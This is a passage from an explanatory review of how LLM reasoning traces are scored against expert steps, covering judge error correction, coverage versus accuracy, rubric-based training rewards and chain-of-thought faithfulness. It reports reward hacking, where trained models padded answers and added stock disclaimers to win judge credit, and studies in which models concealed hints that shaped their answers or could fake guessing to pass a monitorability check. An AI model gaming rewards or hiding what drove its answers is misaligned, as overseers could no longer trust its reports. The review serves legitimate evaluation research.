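Both scores are too high, and the weaker model's score is inflated more because it has more missing steps for the judge to credit by mistake. This shrinks the gap between the models from 20 points to 15. In general, the judge's errors multiply the true gap by $s - f$, which is 0.75 here. With these error rates, the measured coverage is correct only when true coverage is 0.80, and is too high below that point and too low above it.

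Checking a judge requires measuring both how many faulty steps it catches and how many sound steps it rejects. In another part of C2-Faith, researchers rewrote a step so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones, and judges had to spot it. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of these steps, slightly more than o4-mini's 92.0%, but it also rejected 29.6% of sound steps, compared with 10.4% for o4-mini.

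If both error rates are known, rearranging the equation recovers the true coverage:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{measured coverage} - f}{s - f}$$

The corrected values for the two models are (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.60 and (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.40. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers have long used it for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and it works the same way for steps marked as present or missing.

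The correction assumes that the human decisions are correct, so it can't allow for experts who disagree or make mistakes. It also requires the judge to do better than chance, with $s$ greater than $f$, and it becomes unstable when the two rates are close. The judge must make each kind of error at the same rate on the human-labelled steps as on the test, but the share of missing steps can differ between the two.

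That last assumption can easily fail when models write in different styles. Suppose two models have a true coverage of 0.60, but the second writes long traces full of ideas that it later rejects, and the judge wrongly credits it with 30% of the steps it missed, compared with 20% for the first. The second model's measured coverage is 0.69. Correcting that with the first model's error rates gives 0.65, so the second model appears five points better than the first, although their true coverage is the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a small remaining bias can make the wrong model look better when two models are nearly tied. It advises researchers to report the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, and to justify using one set of rates for several models.

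The error rates are estimates too. With about 90 human-labelled steps, half of them present and half missing, the formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues gives the corrected coverage of 0.60 an uncertainty of eight or nine points either way, even with unlimited scored traces. With 200 labelled steps, the uncertainty is still about six points. These figures assume that errors are independent, and the uncertainty would be larger if errors clustered within a few cases. Scoring more traces is cheap, since scoring MedThink-Bench with GPT-4o-mini cost about $0.80, but human labels are scarce. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty with the same number of labels by labelling more of whichever kind of step, present or missing, contributes most to it.

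This correction needs separate figures for overlooked steps and wrongly credited steps. The published checks on MedCaseReasoning and MedR-Bench combine the two in their results of 84 of 89 and 90%, so those results can't be used for it.

### Agreement about an incomplete list

A physician who confirms that a trace contains a listed step has not checked whether the list is complete. Suppose the experts on the pneumonia question had forgotten their third step, about *Staphylococcus aureus*. Two doctors and an LLM judge could then all agree that Llama's trace contains the other two steps. Coverage would be 2/2, even though the trace gives the wrong answer and lacks the fact that decides the question.

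The lawyers' high alpha suggests that the issues are clear enough for different lawyers to interpret them in the same way. Lee and colleagues also take it as evidence that their issue trees are of good quality. But the lawyers' task was to mark the issues on the list, so their agreement could have been just as high if Gemini had left out half of each judgment when it built the trees.

Checking the experts' list of steps requires a different experiment, in which a second group of experts writes its own steps before seeing the first group's. Double annotation, as in MedThink-Bench, is closer to this than auditing whether the listed steps match a source document. If the second group regularly adds steps that the first group accepts as necessary, the original list was incomplete, and correcting for the judge's errors will not recover the missing steps.

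## Does covering the expert's steps mean reasoning well?

If experts have chosen their steps well, a sound solution needs all of them. A trace that lacks one either skips part of the argument or goes wrong before reaching it. The engineering results of Gull and colleagues partly support this. Among the four least accurate models, 63% to 78% of wrong answers lacked at least one milestone that the judge considered necessary. Making GPT-5.4 mini reason for longer, by switching it from its default setting to medium reasoning effort, also raised its accuracy by about 12 percentage points and its milestone coverage by about 6.

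The link between coverage and correctness was weaker for Claude Sonnet 5, one of the best models. Only 20% of its wrong answers lacked a necessary milestone, and most reached every milestone. For a model this strong, high coverage is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

### Do models with higher coverage give better answers?

On MedCaseReasoning, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.710 between models' coverage and their diagnostic accuracy. They suggest that coverage can serve as a proxy for performance.

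The 0.710 correlation is based on eight models. Nine models have both scores, counting the three fine-tuned ones, but the published scores give 0.710 only if m1-7b-23k is left out. Including it lowers the correlation to about 0.61, which is not statistically significant. Even with eight models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.01 to 0.94. Six of the eight are also original and fine-tuned versions of the same three models, so they provide less information than eight unrelated models would.

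Other tests give very different results. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HOLogicBench*, tested models on rule-based problems in law and finance and scored the reasoning of five of them. The published scores give these correlations:

| Test | Models | Correlation between coverage and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning | 8 | 0.71 |
| Gull and colleagues' engineering test | 11 | 0.92 |
| The same test without gpt-oss-20b | 10 | 0.69 |
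| *HOLogicBench* | 5 | 0.10 |

One weak model accounts for much of the engineering correlation, and five models are too few to rule out a relationship in *HOLogicBench*. Even a strong correlation across models would not show that fuller reasoning causes better answers, because a more capable model may write fuller reasoning and also give better answers. Comparing right and wrong attempts by the same model at the same question would be more informative.

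### The effect of choosing correct traces

Scoring a correct trace whenever any of a model's ten attempts succeeded may also have strengthened Wu and colleagues' correlation. Let $a$ be the share of cases with at least one correct attempt, $c_1$ the average coverage of the chosen correct traces, and $c_0$ the average coverage of the incorrect ones. Then

$$\text{measured coverage} = a\,c_1 + (1 - a)\,c_0$$

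Suppose that correct traces cover 70% of the clinicians' reasons and incorrect traces cover 40%, whichever model wrote them. A model that answers half of the cases correctly has an average coverage of 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55. A model that answers 30% correctly has an average coverage of 0.49. Coverage would correlate perfectly with accuracy across such models, even though correct traces are equally complete for every model, and so are incorrect ones.

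If correct traces cover more steps, scoring one random attempt per case would also produce a link, but it wouldn't give models extra credit for their best attempts. With the invented coverage values above, choosing correct traces would raise DeepSeek-R1's score by about five points, because its accuracy was 16 points higher with ten attempts than with one. It would raise the score of Qwen-2.5-7B, the model with the lowest coverage, by about three. The actual gap between the two models is 32 points, so choosing correct traces probably explains little of it.

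### High coverage with low accuracy

On MedThink-Bench, MedGemma-27B had the highest coverage, about 77% of the expert steps by the LLM judge's count, but it answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69.2%, but covered fewer of the expert steps than MedGemma.

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch between accuracy and coverage. A model can reason partly correctly and still give a wrong answer, or reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They add that some models may have seen the answers during training, because the questions came from public data sets. That would raise accuracy but not coverage, since the expert steps were new.

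Research on mathematics makes the second reason more plausible. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines traces that jump to a correct answer after disconnected reasoning. When the researchers made models answer these problems without reasoning, the correct answer was among the 64 leading candidates for 83% of them, compared with 63% of problems where a correct answer followed other kinds of flawed reasoning. The researchers infer that the models had probably memorised many of the answers.

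MedGemma's results may have a simpler explanation. Suppose every question has three expert steps, and MedGemma covers all three when it is right but misses only the deciding step when it is wrong. Its coverage would be 0.384 × 1 + 0.616 × 2/3, or about 0.79, close to its actual coverage. A model can therefore cover most of the steps and still get most of the answers wrong if it tends to fail at the deciding step, as the pneumonia trace did.

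Some of the mismatch could also come from the measurements:

- The judge could score only the reasoning that o3 included in its response. On BLEURT, a trained measure of text similarity, o3 had the lowest score and MedGemma the highest, which suggests that they write quite differently.
- Zhou and colleagues used fixed text patterns to extract each answer. If a model wrote a correct answer in an unexpected form, the program could have marked it wrong.
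- Responses had a limit of 4,096 tokens, so a model that reasoned at length could have run out before answering.
- The coverage score has no penalty for wrong or irrelevant steps, which favours models that mention more.

Comparing the coverage of right and wrong answers for each model would help to separate these explanations.

### Sound solutions by other routes

A low score can also be unfair, because a solver may reach the answer by a valid route that the expert did not take. In the vorticity problem, a model that used a correct shortcut got a coverage score of only 1/3.

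One remedy is to tell the judge how to grade a different valid method. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) instructs the judge to match the method's steps to rubric items that play the same logical role, and not to deduct points automatically for omitting a step the method doesn't need. *RefGrader* (2025), a system for grading competition proofs, is stricter. The steps after an alternative step must still follow logically, the alternative can't contradict key facts in the reference solution, and an incomplete alternative gets no credit.

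These instructions work only if the judge can recognise a valid argument that isn't in the reference. Gull and colleagues cite a study by Krumdick and colleagues in which LLM judges without a correct reference agreed with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. A judge is least likely to recognise a valid argument when it takes an unfamiliar route through a hard problem.

*HOLogicBench* instead lists the valid routes in advance. Its 1,379 cases apply written rules, such as a university's policy on reimbursing expenses. Wu, Xu and colleagues translated the rules into a formal language and verified the answers with Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program. An algorithm then found every minimal derivation of each answer. A derivation is minimal if no other derivation using the same named rules needs only part of its evidence, or uses the same evidence but is smaller. The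 average case has 192 minimal derivations.

Suppose an expense claim needs both a receipt and a manager's approval, and has neither. Either fault alone is enough to reject the claim, so there are two minimal derivations. If a single reference listed both faults, a trace that correctly rejected the claim for lack of a receipt would have a coverage of only 1/2.

To score a trace, a program selects up to three reference derivations with the most similar text. GPT-6-Luna then compares the trace with each one. It labels each unit of the trace as matched, valid but non-reference, incorrect or unsupported, and each reference step as correct, incorrect, unsupported or not covered. If a unit is matched to a reference step, that step must also be matched to the unit, and a program rejects judgements that break this rule.

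The main score, Deriv-F1, is the F1 of precision and coverage. A reference step counts as covered only if the trace establishes it correctly. All reported scores come from the derivation with the highest Deriv-F1, so a trace can't combine its best precision on one derivation with its best coverage on another.

Suppose a trace has five units, of which three match, one is valid but non-reference, and one is incorrect. If the three matching units establish three of four reference steps, precision is 3/5, coverage is 3/4 and Deriv-F1 is 0.67. The valid but non-reference unit is not an error, but it still counts in the denominator of precision. Leaving it out would raise both precision and Deriv-F1 to 0.75.

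*HOLogicBench* also measures the share of critical steps that a trace gets right. A critical step is one that appears in every derivation of that case's answer. The results for 500 cases were:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Coverage | Deriv-F1 | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 (thinking) | 69.0% | 32.6% | 31.5% | 27.8% | 27.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 67.0% | 35.9% | 19.9% | 22.6% | 17.7% |
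| Qwen3-30B (instruct) | 62.4% | 28.7% | 26.9% | 23.9% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 58.2% | 30.9% | 23.7% | 22.9% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.0% | 32.1% | 27.1% | 24.7% | 23.3% |

MiniMax-M3 and Gemini-3.1-Flash were almost equally accurate, but MiniMax-M3 got many more of the critical steps right. Even allowing for other routes, the scores were not close to 100%. These low scores don't prove that most of the necessary reasoning was missing. The references spell out individual logical operations and average about 6,800 tokens across the full benchmark, while the models' outputs average about 445. A human expert who wrote as briefly might also score poorly.

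### When nobody can list the valid routes

The algorithm is guaranteed to find every minimal derivation only if the set of rules is finite and has no circular dependencies, and if the formal version is faithful to the original. Even then, the judge receives at most three derivations, chosen by similarity of wording. It also doesn't receive the original case or the full rules, so it can accept an additional step as valid only if the trace or the reference justifies it.

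Medicine and most engineering design have no closed set of rules from which to generate the solution routes. An evaluator can instead ask several experts for separate solutions and score the trace against the one that fits it best. Each added solution makes an unusual but sound trace more likely to get a fair score, but it also makes a poor trace more likely to match by accident. Scores from tests with different numbers of reference solutions are therefore not directly comparable.

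Focusing on critical steps helps less when the list of routes is incomplete. A step that appears in three experts' solutions may look essential until a fourth expert solves the problem without it. If nobody has written down that fourth route, the coverage score won't show whether a trace that omits the step took that route or skipped something necessary.

### Gaining coverage by mentioning everything

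Wu and colleagues also found that models with longer traces covered more of the clinicians' reasons. The correlation was 0.790, slightly higher than the one with accuracy, but it also rests on only eight data points, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.19 to 0.96. A longer trace may contain more real reasoning or just mention more possibilities, and either would raise a score based only on recall.

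Suppose that an expert reference has five steps. A concise trace has six units, four of which match different expert steps. A second trace lists 40 considerations, including all five in the reference. The second trace has perfect coverage, but it gives the reader little help in deciding what matters:

| Trace | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, 6 units | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
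| Exhaustive, 40 units | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Reporting precision exposes this kind of padding, but it can also penalise sound considerations that the expert left out.

Efficiency, the share of steps that add something, avoids that problem but is easier to score well on. It penalises repeated and irrelevant steps, but 35 extra diagnoses could each count as a new insight if they are all medically possible.

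Weights prevent a trace from making up for a missing essential step with several minor ones. In the pneumonia question, giving the deciding step a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1 lowers the original trace's coverage from 2/3 to 2/4. A trace that includes the deciding step but omits the blood counts rises from 2/3 to 3/4. However, a trace that mentions everything still gets full coverage whatever the weights are, and an expert has to decide which steps are essential.

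Checking the order of steps can help distinguish an argument from a list. Gull and colleagues' milestone matching ignores order, but requiring the expert's exact order would be too strict. In the earlier anaemia example, a doctor could consider the ulcer before or after the cancer, but would need to establish the lack of iron before looking for its cause. A fair measure would check order only where one step depends on another.

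An evaluator can also require the trace to use each consideration rather than just mention it. LEGIT, for example, awards points for issue correctness, which a model doesn't earn by merely listing every legal issue.

### Process scores as training rewards

Padding becomes a greater risk when a score is the reward in training, because the model repeatedly adjusts its behaviour to raise it. When Salimi and colleagues designed CEDAR-GRPO, they decided against rewarding self-correction and expressions of uncertainty because a model could fake the first and overuse the second. They rewarded correct answers, evidence coverage and the direction of the reasoning, and considered the last two harder to fake.

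They trained four small models and tested them on 11 tasks that were not part of the training. On average, accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher than in the original models and 2.7 points higher than after training on correctness alone. It improved for every model on every task. For two of the models, they also tried each process reward separately:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
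|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +5.9 | +3.8 |
| Correctness and evidence coverage | +6.4 | +4.3 |
| Correctness and direction | +6.3 | +3.9 |
| All three | +8.2 | +7.3 |

The figures are changes in average accuracy from the original model, in percentage points. Each process reward added little by itself, but using both raised accuracy by 2.2 and 3.5 points compared with training on correctness alone. This interaction is surprisingly large, and repeated training runs would help show how much of it is due to chance.

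The accuracy gains are good evidence that the models did not merely learn to get high scores from the judge, because the answer checks did not depend on how the judge scored the reasoning. The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weaker. Self-corrections and expressions of uncertainty became more common even without a reward, which Salimi and colleagues interpret as better reasoning. But they counted occurrences per trace, so longer traces could also explain the increase. They also acknowledge that using language models both to reward and to evaluate the reasoning may be circular.

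Other training experiments had less encouraging results. LEGIT's reward improved legal answers, but issue coverage fell. A reward for argument structure produced well-organised but irrelevant text until the researchers also rewarded correct answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards that closely resemble coverage scores. Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what it is supposed to measure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, to answer medical and scientific questions. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that an LLM judge marked as satisfied. They checked the judge against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

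One of the training judges was GPT-4o-mini, which is also the judge for MedThink-Bench. Before training, it wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria, as measured against the panel's majority vote. Among the criteria it newly credited at each checkpoint during training, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A judge's error rate on ordinary traces may therefore be far lower than its error rate on traces from a model trained against it.

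The judges' most common mistake was to credit a criterion that required two parts when the answer contained only one. They also accepted text that was merely on the same general topic, or inferred a claim that the answer never made. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made the same kinds of errors, but about one-seventh as many. In medicine, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of this judge's new credits, with no upward trend.

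Better judging did not solve the whole problem. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. When panel members used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

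| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Only 8.6% depended on verified correctness or on avoiding something undesirable. After training, the model satisfied more of the first kind of criterion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the second than before. Its answers became much longer and contained more false claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy a criterion such as "advise the user to consult a healthcare provider" by adding a stock disclaimer, without really considering safety.

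These results come from model judges, not doctors, and from one training run per setting. They don't prove that the rubric's balance caused the decline, but the pattern is what one would expect from rewarding coverage without adequately penalizing errors or padding.

Researchers can detect some of this gaming during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge to regrade answers to unfamiliar questions and measures how much the training judge overrates them. This can reveal false credit, but if both judges apply the same rubric, it can't show what the rubric leaves out. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test system that deliberately biases the judge so that researchers can study how a model learns to exploit the bias. Known exploits include long answers, flattery and self-praise.

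CEDAR-GRPO's better results may be due to an independent check on the final answer, since a model that padded its reasoning and answered wrongly would lose a third of the reward. Many medical and scientific questions have no single answer that a program can check. For these, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding criteria for specific faults, or updating the rubric as the model's behaviour changes, but they have not yet tested these remedies.

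## Does coverage show how the model reached its answer?

A coverage score comes from comparing two texts, so it doesn't show whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or wrote a justification afterwards. In the fertility study by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's task was to justify treatments that doctors had already chosen, and its traces still received high ratings for coverage.

A model can also do this without instructions. Suppose a model remembers the answer to the pneumonia question from training. It may also know enough medicine to write all three expert steps, and its coverage would then be 3/3. The steps would be true and relevant, but they would be a poor guide to how the model would handle a new patient.

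### Altering and removing steps

Researchers can't directly observe whether a trace is faithful, so they change something and check how the answer changes. One method is to alter a step. Suppose a trace contains the line "4 boxes of 6 pens make 24 pens", and the next step is to subtract the 5 pens a shop has sold. A researcher changes 24 to 29, deletes everything after that line and makes the model continue. If the model writes "29 − 5 = 24", its answer depends on the altered step. If it writes "24 − 5 = 19", it has ignored the step. It may also point out the mistake and correct it.

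Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this test on questions that a model had first answered correctly. The results for Google's Gemma-2-9B were:

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Wrong answer after the change | Right answer, change ignored | Right answer, mistake corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% | 94.5% | 1.6% |
| Exam knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% | 41.5% | 36.3% |
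| Harder reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% |

On school mathematics, replacing a line in the trace with a false one almost never changed the answer. This doesn't prove the original line was useless, because the model still had the question in its input and could work out the number again. But a coverage judge would give the original line full credit, even though the answer barely depended on it.

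The kind of alteration doesn't explain the difference between easy and hard tasks. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the answers were wrong. The last two columns are less reliable than the column of wrong answers, because the share of all continuations ending correctly that an LLM judge labelled as ignoring the change ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions. The models are also small and old. More tasks are easy for stronger models, so if the pattern holds for them, their answers will depend on the written steps in fewer cases.

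Editing the text of a step can overstate how much a model uses that step, because the model may change its answer just to fit the edited text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with changes inside the network. They gave Qwen3-4B chains of facts about made-up words, so it had to look up each link instead of answering from memory. Editing the text of a step produced the predicted new answer 88.2% of the time. Leaving the text alone and replacing the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes each word) at that step did so 76.9% of the time. Replacing the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt did so 83% of the time, so 76.9% is close to the most this method could detect.

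Most of the written steps were therefore actually used, unlike in the school mathematics. The task probably explains the difference, since even the shortest chain requires a lookup. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its written steps less as the chains grew longer, with the figure falling from 68.4% for two links to 29.7% for six.

An older method removes steps or cuts the trace short, then checks whether the answer changes. *CRoS* (2026) points out that this confuses the role of the reasoning with the loss of information in the deleted text. The problem gets worse when such a test is used as a training reward. Models trained this way wrote shorter traces that often failed to derive the final answer explicitly. When models were instead rewarded for being sensitive to inserted mistakes, the share of exploratory steps was 31%, compared with 80% after training on correct answers alone. Training a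 model to pass a faithfulness test can thus remove steps that an expert would want to see.

### Planting hints

A hint test changes the question instead of the trace. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure" to the question. It kept cases where the model was wrong without the hint, was right with it, and did not mention it in the trace. Only three cases were discarded because the trace mentioned the hint.

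The hint is correct in this design, so the trace can contain a sound argument for the right answer. It could even cover every expert step while leaving out why the model changed its answer.

Models may be most likely to omit a hint when it is useful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A helpful hint leads to a correct answer, so an evaluator has little reason to suspect the trace.

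Asking the model about its reasoning afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because its account of how the thinking text affected the answer can be wrong. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the thinking text as if the model had written them. Across 45,000 samples from three reasoning models, the hints reliably changed the answers, but the models systematically concealed the influence.

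### A second meaning of "coverage"

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use "coverage" for something other than agreement with an expert. They ask whether the trace contains all the reasoning that the model needed to produce its own answer. They work at Google DeepMind, and their aim is to help people who read traces for signs of misbehaviour, which is possible only if the relevant reasoning is in the text. An LLM judge gives each trace a score from 0 to 4:

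| Score | How much of the necessary reasoning the trace contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Just a few of the relevant ideas and steps |
| 2 | Some, but several important ones are missing |
| 3 | Most, but not all |
| 4 | All |

In one example, the problem is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A trace that contains only the computation √25 = 5 scores 2 for coverage because it omits the steps that lead to 25. A trace with all the arithmetic but no mention of Pythagoras's theorem scores 3, and adding the theorem raises the score to 4. The same argument in German also scores 4 for coverage, but if the question was in English, it gets 0 for legibility, which is scored separately.

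The judge has no list of expert steps. It considers whether the person who asked the question could follow the trace to the answer without further reasoning of any difficulty. Applied to the pneumonia question, where the right answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*, the two kinds of coverage would diverge as follows:

| Trace | Expert steps covered | Emmons score |
|---|---|---|
| Contains steps 2 and 3, then the right answer | 2/3 | 4 |
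| States that the model is guessing at random, then the right answer | 0/3 | 4 |
| Contains steps 1 and 2, then the wrong answer | 2/3 | Not scored |
| Contains all three steps, but the model relied on a hint that the trace omits | 3/3 | 4 |

The first trace loses expert credit for omitting the blood counts, but a reader can reach the answer without them. The second gets full marks under a special rule for multiple-choice questions, because an admitted guess shows how the model chose its answer. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit this rule by reasoning outside the trace and claiming to guess. The third has no score because they grade only correct answers, so that a confused attempt at a hard problem doesn't count as a lack of transparency.

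Both measures give the last trace a perfect score. Emmons and colleagues state that their measure is distinct from faithfulness, since it detects whether a sufficient argument is present, and the model may not have used that argument. To make such a mismatch less likely, they test only difficult questions, assuming that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve them. Jia and Mu's results give this assumption some support, but also show that a false step often leaves the answer unchanged on harder tasks.

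Five reasoning models scored between 95% and 99% of the maximum. DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.1%, although its traces covered only 64.2% of the clinicians' reasons on MedCaseReasoning. The two figures come from different questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but they are compatible because a trace can lead a reader to the answer without excluding every disease that the doctors excluded.

The scores near 100% may also be somewhat too high. The judge's scores fell when Emmons and colleagues deleted paragraphs or important steps, but the judges in C2-Faith, which were also not given the complete solution, scored shortened solutions far too high.

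### Which steps mattered to the model?

Experts select steps because they matter to the argument. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured which steps mattered to the model. They stopped a trace after each step and had the same model finish it 50 times. Let $p_t$ be the share of these continuations after step $t$ that reach the original final answer. Then

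$$\text{importance of step } t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

Two steps in one geometry solution look almost the same. The first is about a possible error in the problem's set-up, and the second is about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The first step didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

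With 50 continuations, chance can move $p_t$ by several percentage points. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts and called a step consequential only if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than 10 points. Such steps were rare, making up 1.8% of those that Qwen3-1.7B wrote in the main test set with its thinking mode off.

The researchers then tested whether other language models could identify the consequential steps from the text. The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, achieved only about a ninth of the maximum score that measurement noise would allow. Training helped mainly with wrong answers, where the trained judges reached about half of that maximum, compared with 10% to 20% for correct answers. Part of the difference may arise because the consequential step in a wrong answer is often the one that states the final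 answer, which makes it easy to identify.

A step of zero importance can still be logically necessary. If a model would calculate part of an expression correctly every time, writing the result down doesn't change its chance of success, but the answer still depends on that result. An expert would be right to include the step, and a coverage judge to credit it. Du and colleagues also found that switching on thinking mode raised the share from 24% to 61% for traces that were likely to end correctly when continued from any point, including the start. This shows that no particular written step was decisive. It doesn't show that the problems were effectively solved before the response began, as Du and colleagues suggest, because every continuation contained more reasoning.

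They also combined their measure with a hint test. Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 everyday disputes in which most people thought that the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step, meaning a step that noticeably affected the verdict. When given a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. It still wrote out its reasoning, but only 15% of the traces contained a consequential step.

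These experiments used small models and mostly mathematics problems, so the percentages may not apply to larger models or to medicine. But the results are a reason not to treat a judge's opinion about which steps look important as evidence of what influenced the answer.

### How traces affect readers

Even an unfaithful trace could be useful if it helped people notice a wrong answer. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested how traces affect readers. They randomly assigned 559 people to three groups, and each person used an AI model to help solve ten logic questions like those in the American law school admission test. One group saw only the model's answer. Another saw the full trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. The third saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer. The researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly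 only half the time.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

All three groups greatly overestimated their scores. The overestimate was largest in the group that saw full traces, but only because that group answered fewer questions correctly. Its estimates were almost the same as the answer-only group's. In every group, participants' estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores.

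The lower score with full traces may not be due to the traces alone. GPT-5 provides only summaries, so the full-trace group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models were equally accurate on the ten questions, but they could differ in how clearly they wrote and how well they answered follow-up questions. The button was another difference. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is easier to interpret because both groups used GPT-5. In that comparison, summaries increased trust but did not improve performance.

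Fernandes and colleagues showed that people can find a system more trustworthy when they see its reasoning, without becoming better at the task. They did not score the traces for coverage, so the study can't show whether a more complete trace would have helped.

### Hidden and summarised traces

Wu and colleagues could not give o3 a coverage score on MedCaseReasoning because its full reasoning was unavailable. Some developers still do not provide raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide that covers Claude Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns it. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer Claude models hide the summary by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* also offers a summary on request but no raw reasoning, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries as the only output of the model's thoughts. The OpenAI guide is based on GPT-5.5 and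 the Google guide on the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, so they may not apply to later models.

Open-weight models are the main exception, because anyone who runs them can read everything they write. OpenAI's hosted models don't return their full reasoning, but *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return it from the company's open-weight model.

A summary's coverage score depends on both the model's reasoning and the summariser's choices. Suppose two models' full traces cover 90% and 75% of the expert steps. If the summariser keeps 80% of the covered steps from the first trace and 96% from the second, both summaries have a coverage of 72%. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but an expert's list may include a step that briefly rules out a rare disease, which a summariser would drop. DeepSeek-R1's answers on MedR-Bench similarly left out some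 of the doctors' steps that its thinking text contained.

Summaries also rule out most of the faithfulness tests. Claude never receives the summary of its own thinking, so editing the summary can't affect its answer. When the thinking is hidden, the system ignores any text that a user puts in its place. Outside researchers therefore can't alter a step or restart the model from the middle of its reasoning, as Jia and Mu, and Du and colleagues, did. They can still plant a hint in the question, but if the summary doesn't mention it, they can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

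### Using coverage when faithfulness is unknown

Expert coverage is still useful when people need the text itself. If a treatment plan omits a contraindication, the doctor who reads it lacks that warning, even if the model's hidden reasoning included it. Similarly, a list of factors for a transport study is incomplete without fuel prices, however the model produced it. In these cases, an evaluator should score the text that readers will see. If that is only a summary, the lack of a raw trace matters less.

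Coverage is much weaker evidence about what the model will do next. Suppose a model's trace includes the expert step that a patient's poor kidney function requires a lower dose. To find out whether this step affects the recommendation, an evaluator can change the kidney result to normal and ask again. Shen and colleagues used such questions to train MedGuideX, but they can also test a model, even one whose reasoning is hidden. If the recommended dose stays low after the kidney result becomes normal, the model was probably not relying on the kidney step, even though that step counted toward its coverage.
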